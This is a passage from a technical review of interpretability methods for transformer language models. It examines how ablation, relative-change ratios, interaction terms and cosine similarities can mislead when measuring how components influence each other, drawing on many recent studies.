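The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the source's influence. Of the 81 directions the source could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was positive for 16 of these, which passed on the source's signal, and negative for the other 52, which contributed more as the signal weakened. The researchers call those 52 *counterweights*. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

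According to Ahmad and colleagues, self-repair releases an opposition that already exists in the clean run. If they are right, a counterweight's response to ablation describes normal dependence, but with a negative sign. They also found that later directions responded more strongly when their input weights were better aligned with the source's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The weights could therefore help predict which later components would respond, though alignment was about as strongly related to how much a direction contributed in the clean run.

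The evidence covers one task and only the directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The researchers also measured each direction's contribution to the final verdict, not its activation. A simple extension would be to measure a later component's activation at several ablation strengths. A linear change would suggest that the component responds to the source in ordinary use, while a sudden jump outside the natural range would suggest that the ablation itself caused the response.

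In the cases checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later directions' contributions. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because the two percentages have different denominators. Also, swapping in an activation from a similar statement doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas replacing a head's output often does.

Other work suggests that self-repair comes from added support for the answer as well as from reduced opposition to it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates ten heads in GPT-2 XL and finds 0.97 logits of repair in the score gap between answers. Of this, 0.51 came from other components supporting the answer more, and the rest from weaker suppression and normalisation. With twenty or more heads ablated, the added support was at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression. A component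 that adds support after an ablation may still follow a straight line with a negative slope, so the two sets of results could be compatible, but the paper's breakdown alone doesn't show whether they are.

### Redundant and jointly necessary sources

Self-repair requires a component to change after the ablation. Redundancy can hide a source's influence even if every other source behaves exactly as before. Suppose sources A and B each output 1, and consider three possible targets:

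| Target | Clean value | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Sum of the single changes | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, either source alone is enough to activate the target fully, so ablating one has no effect, even though the target depends entirely on the pair. In the second row, the target needs both sources, so ablating either one removes its whole activation. These two effects can't be added as if A and B were each responsible for 100% of the activation. The single effects sum to the joint effect only in the last row.

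The difference between the joint change and the sum is the *interaction*:

$$
I_{AB} = \Delta T_{AB} - \Delta T_A - \Delta T_B
$$

It is −1 in the first row, +1 in the second and 0 in the third. Both nonlinear cases can easily arise in a transformer. A neuron that subtracts 1 from A + B and then applies a ReLU needs both sources. An attention head can behave like the first row because the softmax hardly changes when one of two large contributions to an attention score is removed, as in the earlier example where each source added 4.

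Freezing the components between source and target can reveal an effect that self-repair would hide, because it prevents B from increasing its output after A is ablated. It doesn't reveal an effect hidden by redundancy. In the first row, B never changes, so the target stays at 1 whether or not the researcher freezes B. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing B's output in the clean and ablated runs, since it changes only under self-repair.

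Evidence from model outputs suggests that the amount of redundancy varies a lot between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that accept images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. Ablating a group of heads that promote the learned answer often made the model switch to a different answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating any one of these heads alone was not enough to cause the switch in 85.5% of the examples where ablating the group did. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

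Those percentages overstate how interchangeable the heads are. Even when a single ablation didn't change the answer, it lowered the score advantage of the learned answer by 0.2 to 1.7. Several heads may each add a modest amount, as in the third row of the table, so that the answer changes only when their total falls below a threshold. Measuring a continuous activation would distinguish this from a case where either head alone is enough.

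The effect of ablating components together should also be compared with the sum of their individual effects, not the average. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating components of one class individually on a sorting task changed accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper reports that the joint effect is 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is 43.8 divided by 3.1, the average effect of one component. An additive prediction would multiply 3.1% by the number of components. If there were ten, the prediction would be 31%, and the joint effect would be only 1.4 times as large.

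Some measures of effect aren't additive even when the sources don't interact. Suppose one ablation changes a vector target by (3, 0) and another by (0, 4), and together they change it by (3, 4), exactly the sum of the two vectors. The separate changes have lengths 3 and 4, which add to 7, but the joint change has length 5. Comparing 7 with 5 wrongly suggests redundancy. Adding the signed changes before calculating the length avoids this error.

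The opposite error can occur with KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small changes, doubling a shift in the output scores roughly quadruples the divergence. If two sources each cause the same small shift, their joint effect will therefore be about twice the sum of their separate effects, even if they don't interact. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of heads involved in sycophancy, uses this measure. Ablating ten heads together had 0.963 times the summed effect of ablating each one separately for one form of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. The higher ratios may partly reflect the measure, so they are weak evidence that the heads depend on each other.

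### Choosing which sources to ablate together

Testing every combination of sources is impossible in all but the smallest models. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and redundancy can involve more than two heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the work by starting from a set of sources that the researcher already considers important. For a scalar target, the effect of ablating a candidate $u$ after removing that set, $S$, is

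$$
\Delta T_{u\mid S} = \Delta T_{S\cup\{u\}} - \Delta T_S
$$

The researcher compares this with $\Delta T_u$, the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model. The difference combines all interactions between $u$ and members of $S$, including those that involve several members at once. Apart from the clean run and one run without $S$, each candidate needs only two runs.

The paper proves that measuring each component separately in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. For example, suppose source A outputs 1, and the target is the sum of its inputs. A backup outputs 1 only when A is missing, and an irrelevant component always outputs 0. In the intact model, both the backup and the irrelevant component output 0, and ablating either has no effect. Without A, ablating the backup lowers the target from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

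To test the method in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed the three main name-copying heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effect on the output grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name-copying heads rather than to damage in general. Freezing the normalisation denominators raised the original 94.1% to 98.3%, so rescaling did not create the pattern.

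Removing the main heads and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The method was less precise on a wider range of head types in the same model. Its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did. All of these tests used the model's output, but a researcher could rank sources the same way by their conditional effect on a later component.

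Another approach is to build up a set of sources gradually and test the whole set at each step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. Ablating a single head removed 91% of the response with the symbols in one order, but ablating twelve heads removed only 66% in another order. The search can miss redundant sources. If either of two heads is enough to produce the response, ablating the first alone does not reduce it, so a search that relied only on ablation would have no basis for adding that head to the set.

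The paper therefore also replaces the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite symbol counts, and checks whether the response moves towards its value on those prompts. This guards against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect. When the target is a later component, one can similarly insert the source's output from a second prompt and check whether the target's activation moves towards its value on that prompt. If the activation changes but doesn't move towards that value, the inserted output may have disrupted the target without giving it the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

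## What a relative-change ratio shows

After an ablation, a researcher usually reduces the change in the target to a single number. Many divide it by the target's clean size, because a change of 2 means little for a vector of length 100 but a lot for one of length 3. If $c$ is the target's vector in the clean run and $\bar{c}$ its vector in the ablated run, the relative change is

$$
R = \frac{\lVert \bar{c} - c \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert}
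$$

For a single feature with clean activation $a$ and ablated activation $\bar{a}$, the relative-change ratio is $|\bar{a} - a| / |a|$. Csordás and colleagues used the first form in their layer-skipping experiments, and Ameisen and colleagues used the second to test their feature graphs.

### Different changes with the same ratio

The squared length of the difference between two vectors is

$$
\lVert \bar{c} - c \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{c} \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2 - 2\,\bar{c}\cdot c
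$$

Let $g = \lVert \bar{c} \rVert / \lVert c \rVert$ be the ablated length relative to the clean length, and let $k$ be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Dividing both sides by $\lVert c \rVert^2$ gives

$$
R^2 = 1 + g^2 - 2gk
$$

The ratio therefore mixes a change in length with a change in direction, and different combinations can give the same value:

| What happens to the target's contribution | $g$ | $k$ | $R$ |
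|---|---|---|---|
| It halves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It grows by half | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It turns by 29 degrees at constant length | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The source supported the target in the first row and suppressed it in the second. In the third, it changed the direction of the target's contribution but not its length. An $R$ of 0.5 alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It does show that the target's contribution after ablation is between half and one and a half times its clean length, and that its direction has changed by at most 30 degrees.

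A feature's activation is a single number, so an $R$ of 0.5 means that it either halved or grew by half. Most features can't have a negative activation, so a decrease gives them an $R$ of at most 1. If one of these features has an $R$ above 1, its activation must have more than doubled after the ablation.

### Ratios above 1

$R$ exceeds 1 whenever $g$ is greater than $2k$. For this to happen, a contribution that keeps its direction must more than double in length, and one that keeps its length must turn by more than 60 degrees. A contribution that turns by more than 90 degrees gives a ratio above 1 at any length. If the contribution disappears, $R$ is exactly 1.

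The ratio can therefore exceed 1, so a value of 1 does not represent complete dependence. But a heat map with a scale from 0 to 1, such as those of Csordás and colleagues, uses the same colour for a contribution that vanished, one that tripled and one that reversed. In the earlier toy model, removing layer A's contribution from layer C's input changed layer C's contribution from −0.75 to +0.25. The ratio is 1.33, but on this scale it would look as if layer C had added nothing after the removal. Limiting the scale keeps differences among low values visible, but researchers who do this should also report how many values exceed the limit.

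### Small denominators

Suppose ablating a source raises one feature from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 10 to 12. The relative changes are 2 and 0.2, so the first feature's ratio is ten times the second's, even though its activation changed by only a tenth as much. If the two features have decoder vectors of similar length, the change in the second feature affects the model's activations far more.

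The ratio is undefined for a feature that is inactive in the clean run, because its clean activation is zero. Ablation can still switch the feature on if the source was suppressing it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for familiar names keep "can't answer" features inactive. Leaving out undefined ratios would discard some of the clearest cases of suppression. Adding a small constant to the denominator doesn't help much, because the ratio then depends on the constant. A feature that rises from 0 to 5 would get a ratio of 500 with a constant of 0.01 and 5,000 with a constant of 0.001. It is better to report the absolute change, or to divide it by the feature's typical activation on inputs where it is active.

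Other normalised measures have the same weakness. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports how much of a model's accuracy remains after skipping layers, and warns against trusting large percentage changes when the original accuracy is 10% or less. For example, a model whose accuracy goes from 2% to 3% has retained 150% of its accuracy.

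*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* predicts the effect of ablating attention heads from the heads' individual outputs. It proves that the error bound for its normalised score is the raw error bound divided by the clean response, so a smaller clean response gives a larger bound. In Pythia-410M, the clean response was 0.239 with the symbols in one order and about 3.18 in random order. A raw error of 0.1 would be 42% of the first response and 3% of the second.

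### Combining tokens and prompts

One cell of a heat map can summarise thousands of ratios, one for each token of each prompt. For example, suppose a target's clean contribution has length 10 at four tokens and ablation changes it by 1 at each of them, so all four ratios are 0.1. At a fifth token the ratio is 2, which could come from a tiny contribution or a large one:

| Fifth token | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Maximum ratio | Ratio of averages |
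|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean length 0.1, change 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Clean length 10, change 20 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.48 |

The mean, median and maximum are the same in both rows because they depend only on the five ratios. The last column divides the average change by the average clean length, which amounts to weighting each ratio by the clean length at that token:

$$
\frac{\sum_i \lVert \bar{c}_i - c_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert c_i \rVert} = \sum_i w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert c_j \rVert}
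$$

Tiny contributions hardly affect this summary, and it can include tokens where the target was inactive. However, a few tokens with very large contributions can dominate it.

The median describes an ordinary token, so it would miss a layer that has its main effect at one token in a hundred. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because it would detect such a layer. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applies their method to models that gain layers during training. For effects on later tokens, it also takes the maximum over several split points between earlier and later tokens.

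However, a maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens. If each of $n$ tokens has an independent probability $p$ of a ratio above some level, the probability that the maximum exceeds that level is

$$
1 - (1-p)^n
$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Tokens in the same text are related, which usually slows the growth, but adding tokens can never lower a maximum. The maximum is also the summary most likely to pick out a token with a tiny denominator.

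Two maxima are comparable only if they cover similar numbers of tokens, because a maximum tends to rise as the sample grows. A high value from the ten maths problems used by Csordás and colleagues would be more surprising than the same value from a hundred problems. Comparing layers within one heat map is safer, because the layers share the same tokens. A high percentile, such as the 99th, would still emphasise rare large effects without this steady rise.

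Averaging afterwards doesn't remove the problem. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues averages a layer's effect over later layers, but each value in that average is already a maximum. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* uses a version based on the model's output, which finds the largest change within each example and then averages over examples. Adding examples no longer tends to raise the result, but using longer examples still can.

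### Order and size

Researchers sometimes test predicted effects by calculating their rank correlation with measured ratios. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their influence scores and obtained 0.72. A high correlation means that pairs of components with higher predictions tended to have higher ratios, but not necessarily larger absolute changes. For one target on one prompt, all sources share the same denominator, so ratios and absolute changes rank them the same way. Across targets, the order can reverse, as it does for the features that rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 10 to 12.

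A rank correlation doesn't show how large the effects are. Because $R$ has no sign, the correlation also can't test whether a prediction got the direction of an effect right.

Effects in different models can follow a similar pattern at very different scales. *reward-lens* (2026) studies reward models, which score the answers of other models. It compares each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching that component. For helpfulness in one model, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but the first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31. Another model showed a similar mismatch with effects about 300 times smaller. A rank correlation could be the same in both models, so a researcher who wants to test the size of predicted effects has to compare them with measured changes in the target's own units, for instance by calculating the average squared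 error.

### How much effects vary between prompts

An ablation measures an effect exactly for one prompt, but the effect can be quite different for another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For each connection between an earlier and a later component, they replaced the value passed along it with the value from an altered prompt, and recorded the change in the model's output. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. For estimates from edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

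An average can still be useful with this much variation. If the prompts are independent and the standard deviation is half the average effect, the standard error is about 16% of the average for 10 prompts and 5% for 100. If the standard deviation equals the average effect, the standard error rises to about 32% and 10%.

The variation matters more when researchers use the averages to select components, since a small error can move an effect across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues tested this by *bootstrapping*, or drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original set to make new sets of the same size. They made 100 such sets and searched for a circuit with each, using fast gradient-based estimates. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models.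 Two circuits of 100 connections each with this overlap would share about 72.

With newly generated prompts instead of resampled ones, the overlap was higher, at 0.790. Sampling error alone can't easily explain the difference, because new sets of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrapped ones. On a task about comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the median effect instead of the sum lowered the overlap with a reference circuit from 0.571 to 0.086. But the two circuits had only 10 and 16 connections, so changing a few of them could change the overlap a lot.

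These experiments measured effects on the output, and Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for only one task in one small model. Some evidence suggests that effects on later components also depend on the prompt. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B whether two connections in a graph were both present. They added the same vector to an attention head's output with the second connection present and with it absent, and measured the response of a later head. When the second connection was present, so that the first one decided the answer, the average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. These ratios correspond to increases of about 18% and 24% in the length of the response.

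One reason for such differences is that a component's effect can depend on the state of other components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the usual patching effect includes these interactions. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and inserted activations, and are negligible if the model responds almost linearly between the two. Repeating an experiment with a smaller intervention can therefore help show whether interactions cause the variation. An average effect describes a particular population of prompts and interventions, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes that population in its formal definition of the measurement.

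A researcher can bootstrap a confidence interval for an average ratio by resampling whole prompts rather than tokens, because tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. Bootstrapping works badly for a maximum. No resample can contain a higher value than the original data, and with ten prompts, about 65% of resamples include the prompt with the highest ratio and so return the same maximum. The interval would look narrow even if a new prompt could easily have a ratio above it.

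### Measures that keep the sign

For a single feature, a researcher can keep the sign by subtracting the clean activation from the ablated one and not taking the absolute value. For a vector, they can measure the part of the change that lies along the clean contribution:

$$
\frac{(\bar{c} - c)\cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2} = gk - 1
$$

This gives −0.5 for a contribution that halves, +0.5 for one that grows by half, and about −0.13 for one that turns by 29 degrees. The rest of the change is perpendicular to the clean contribution and has a relative length of $g\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The squares of the two parts sum to $R^2$, so reporting both shows what kind of change produced the ratio.

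Other normalised scores that use absolute values can also hide a reversal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* measures how much of a response an ablation removes as 1 minus the absolute ablated response divided by the absolute clean response. If the clean response is 2 and ablation reverses it to −2, the score is 0, the same as if the ablation had no effect. The paper also defines a signed version without normalisation, which would be 2 − (−2) = 4. The paper's score for replacing the heads' outputs with averages from another condition has a similar ambiguity. If the clean response is 2, a replacement that moves the output by 5 in the expected direction scores −0.5, the same as one that moves it by 1 in the wrong direction.

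Mohapatra and Bassett use a signed measure that doesn't require the target's clean size. They apply it to three attention heads at increasing depths and a later point in the residual stream, always at the last token of the prompt:

1. For each of these sites, calculate the difference between its average activations under two task instructions, and remove the part that separates true answers from false ones. The result is the site's reference direction.
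2. Project the site's activations on a set of reference prompts onto this direction, and use their standard deviation as the unit.
3. Shift the source head's output by two units along its direction, first one way and then the other, and recompute everything after it each time.
4. Project the target's activation onto its own reference direction in both runs.

With $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for the target's two positions and $\delta = 2$ for the size of the shift, the influence of source $i$ on target $j$ is

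$$
I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{2\delta}
$$

If the target is at 0.30 after the positive shift and 0.10 after the negative one, the influence is 0.05, which means that shifting the source by one standard deviation moves the target by 0.05 of its own standard deviation. A negative influence means that a positive shift in the source lowers the target's value along its direction. This doesn't necessarily mean that the source suppresses the target, because the researcher chooses which way each direction points, and reversing either one reverses the sign.

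The unit stays the same for every prompt, so a target near zero on one prompt doesn't inflate the result. But the measure misses any response at right angles to the target's reference direction. It is also zero if both shifts move the target by the same amount in the same direction. Because the measure shifts the source instead of ablating it, it shows how the target responds to changes in the source, not how much of the target's current activation depends on the source.

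Mohapatra and Bassett compared two tasks that used the same facts about a graph. In one, the model had to check whether two connections formed a path, and in the other, whether a direct connection existed. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the second changed from −0.0145 in the path task to 0.00101 in the direct-connection task. An unsigned measure would show the decrease but not the change of sign. The second value is so close to zero that it is safer to conclude that a negative influence nearly disappeared than that it became positive. The first head's influence on the third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, so the head had not simply become less influential.

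A single reference direction covers only a small part of a head's output, so for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B without fine-tuning, the researchers also estimated a matrix that predicts how a later head's whole output changes when an earlier head's output changes. They estimated it twice for each prompt, before and after editing the model's activations to switch which fact the model read. They then changed a fact in the earlier head's output and tried to predict the later head's response. Using the matrix for the current condition (before or after the edit) instead of the average of the two reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Each matrix came from the same prompt as the response it predicted, so the test does not show whether influences measured on one prompt can predict effects on another.

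## What a cosine similarity shows

The relative change combines a change in length with a change in direction. To measure direction alone, researchers often report a cosine similarity,

$$
\cos(x, y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}
$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. If the target is a single number, such as a feature's activation, the cosine can only show whether two values have the same sign.

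Studies of how layers affect each other calculate cosines between different pairs of vectors, so a cosine of 0.8 in one paper can measure something unrelated to a cosine of 0.8 in another.

### Three different comparisons

Suppose the residual stream entering a layer is (10, 0) and the layer contributes (−3, 4). After a researcher ablates an earlier component, the layer contributes (0, 5) instead, so its contribution changes by (3, 1). The researcher had predicted a change of (1, −3).

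| Vectors compared | Question | Cosine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's clean contribution and the stream entering the layer | Does the layer add to what is already in the stream or work against it? | −0.6 |
| The layer's clean and ablated contributions | Does the ablation turn the target's output in another direction? | 0.8 |
| The predicted and measured changes | Did the researcher predict the direction of the effect? | 0 |

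The first cosine involves no ablation, so it can't show that one component affects another. The cosine between clean and ablated contributions is the $k$ in the earlier formula for the relative change.

Comparing whole outputs can give a high cosine similarity even if the prediction is useless, because the predicted and actual outputs share everything that the ablation did not change. If an output has length 10 and an ablation adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine between the clean and ablated outputs is 0.995. A researcher who predicted no change would therefore seem almost exactly right. Subtracting the clean output from both before comparing them removes the shared part.

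*DifFRACT* replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and calculates the cosine similarity between the final image representations of the original and altered models on 512 prompts. This measures how closely the altered model reproduces the original's final output, but not whether the transcoders would respond to an ablation as the MLPs would.

### Erasing and strengthening features

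In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the average cosine between each layer's contribution and the stream entering that layer, and did the same for the attention and MLP sublayers separately. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly became positive near the middle of the model, where the relative size of the contributions also dropped.

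They interpret the sign by assuming that different features occupy directions at right angles to each other. A layer with a negative cosine then erases features from the stream, one with a positive cosine strengthens features already there, and one with a zero cosine writes something new. On this reading, Llama mostly erases information in the later part of its first half and mostly strengthens existing features in its second half.

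Csordás and colleagues state two limits to this interpretation. Models may store features in *superposition*, fitting in more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Writing a new feature could then give a positive or negative cosine. The cosine also hides new features when a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening old ones. In the example above, the layer removes 3 from the first coordinate and writes 4 to the empty second one. The cosine of −0.6 suggests erasure, although the new part is larger.

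Erasing one feature and strengthening another can also cancel in the cosine. If the stream is (5, 5) and a layer adds (−2, 2), the layer weakens the first feature and strengthens the second, but the cosine between the two vectors is zero.

A positive cosine may not reflect features of the text. If every token's stream contained the same large constant vector, and the late layers each added a little more of it, the cosine would be positive at every token even though the layers had strengthened nothing specific to that token. Comparing a layer's contribution at one token with the stream at an unrelated token would help detect this. If the cosine stayed about the same, a constant vector would be the more likely explanation.

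### Comparing predicted and measured changes

Ameisen and colleagues used the cosine similarity between changes to test the model they calculate their graphs from. This *local replacement model* replaces the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder and freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators. It also adds back the transcoder's reconstruction errors on one prompt as constants, so its activations on that prompt exactly match the original model's. The two models may still produce those activations by different mechanisms, in which case they should respond differently to a disturbance.

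The researchers therefore disturbed both models in the same way at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in the original model too. They used three kinds of perturbation:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream
- adding a random direction to the residual stream
- changing an earlier feature.

They consider the last kind the most realistic. Random directions may fall where the model is relatively inactive, while encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive. They subtracted each model's clean activations from its perturbed ones at each later layer and compared the two changes.

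One layer after the perturbation, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error about 0.4. For the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model, this cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. At later layers, the directions of the two changes diverged gradually, but their lengths came to differ by a very large amount. Larger transcoders did worse on length and slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately.

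Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the lengths are wrong because the replacement model's normalisation denominators stay fixed when the stream is perturbed. A perturbation perpendicular to the stream and equal to it in length would raise the original model's denominator by 41%, but the replacement model would still divide by the clean value. Repeating the test with the original model's denominators also frozen would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

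Ordinary transcoders gave similar cosines. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. The error depends on the size of the perturbation, so for this comparison the researchers scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by a constant proportion.

### What 0.8 and 0.4 imply together

For one predicted change and one measured change, let $k$ be their cosine and $g$ the predicted length divided by the measured length. The normalised error follows the same identity as the squared relative change, and we can split it into two parts:

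$$
1 + g^2 - 2gk = (1-k^2) + (g-k)^2
$$

The first part arises because the prediction has the wrong direction, so rescaling the prediction can't remove it. With a cosine of 0.8, this part is 0.36. If the total error is 0.4, the second part is 0.04, so $g$ must be 0.2 above or below 0.8. The prediction was therefore either the right length or 0.6 times the right length.

| Predicted length ÷ measured length | Normalised error at a cosine of 0.8 |
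|---|---|
| 0 (no change predicted) | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.20 |

A prediction with a cosine of 0.8 does no better than predicting no change if it is 1.6 times as long as the actual change. This is why the error can grow so much at later layers while the cosine declines only gradually.

Ameisen and colleagues report averages, and the identity need not hold for averages. Suppose one prediction has exactly the right direction but is 1.4 times the measured length, which gives an error of 0.16. Another has a cosine of 0.6 and is 0.6 times the measured length, which gives an error of 0.64. The average cosine is 0.8 and the average error is 0.4, but neither prediction has a cosine of 0.8 or the right length. Reporting the distribution of $g$ would show whether the replacement model tends to predict changes that are too long or too short.

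When a researcher compares whole residual streams, a high cosine one layer after a perturbation may also reflect the injected vector, which is still present in both models. Suppose this vector has length 1, and the original model's next layer responds by adding a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement model that didn't respond at all would still get a cosine of 0.8 and a normalised error of 0.36. Comparing only what the next layer adds would remove this advantage, as it does in layer-skipping experiments.

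A stricter test leaves out the residual stream and compares a transcoder directly with the MLP it imitates. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) calculated the *Jacobian* of each, a matrix that describes how every output responds to a tiny change in every input. They flattened the two matrices into vectors and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of this agreement came from features whose weights closely matched a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

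The two results don't conflict. The Jacobian covers tiny changes in all input directions, including many in which activations may rarely vary, whereas Ameisen and colleagues made larger changes in selected directions. They also studied a different model and kind of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski briefly examined two open cross-layer transcoders and found that the features that relied most on writing to several layers tended to match neurons least. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation.

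### How much agreement to expect by chance

The cosine between two random directions in a $d$-dimensional space is zero on average and typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.01. By this standard, even a cosine of 0.1 would be far too large to be a coincidence.

Real activations don't behave like random directions. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) states that expected cosines approach zero as dimensions increase when a vector's components are independent, have the same distribution, and have a mean of zero. Activations can break all of these conditions, because a few coordinates may be much larger than the rest and have nearly the same value for every token.

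Timkey and van Schijndel (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021) measured cosines between the activations of randomly paired tokens in four language models with 768 dimensions. In layer 11 of one of them, XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In the final layer, the coordinate that contributed most to the cosine averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

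The dominant coordinates also largely determined which tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from GPT-2's last layer, the cosines computed without them explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. But when they set individual coordinates to zero, those that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. A cosine can therefore mainly reflect coordinates that have little effect on what the model predicts.

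More recent models show a similar concentration, though not in every layer. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it with the *participation ratio*,

$$
\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}
$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction, after subtracting their average. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all directions vary equally, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. It also gives a better estimate of chance agreement. For two independent vectors with an average of zero, the expected square of $x\cdot y$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the expected squared length of each is $\sum_i \lambda_i$. If their lengths don't vary much, the typical size of their cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$.

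| Final layer of | Dimensions | Participation ratio | Chance cosine if all directions varied equally | Chance cosine from the participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the participation ratio is only 1.02. A few tokens with extremely long streams, such as the first token of a text, can supply nearly all the variance, so a ratio this low doesn't necessarily mean that most tokens there point along the same line.

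Different measures of concentration can disagree for the same reason. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of the stream and the MLP outputs is about 90% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. The paper left out rare vectors of extreme length. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds that the *stable rank* of queries, keys and values is low in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank compares the total size of the activations with their size along the strongest direction, so one very strong direction makes it low no matter how many weaker ones there are. Neither measure can replace a baseline calculated on the vectors the researcher compares.

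### Correcting for dominant directions

The simplest correction is *centring*, or subtracting the average vector before calculating cosines. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does this when it compares the token embeddings of current language models. Centring removes a constant vector but not uneven variance. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring makes the average random cosine approach zero however the data are spread. For example, if all the centred vectors lie on one line, with half pointing each way, every cosine is 1 or −1 but the average is about zero. The participation ratios in the table come from centred data, so centring alone wouldn't lower those chance cosines.

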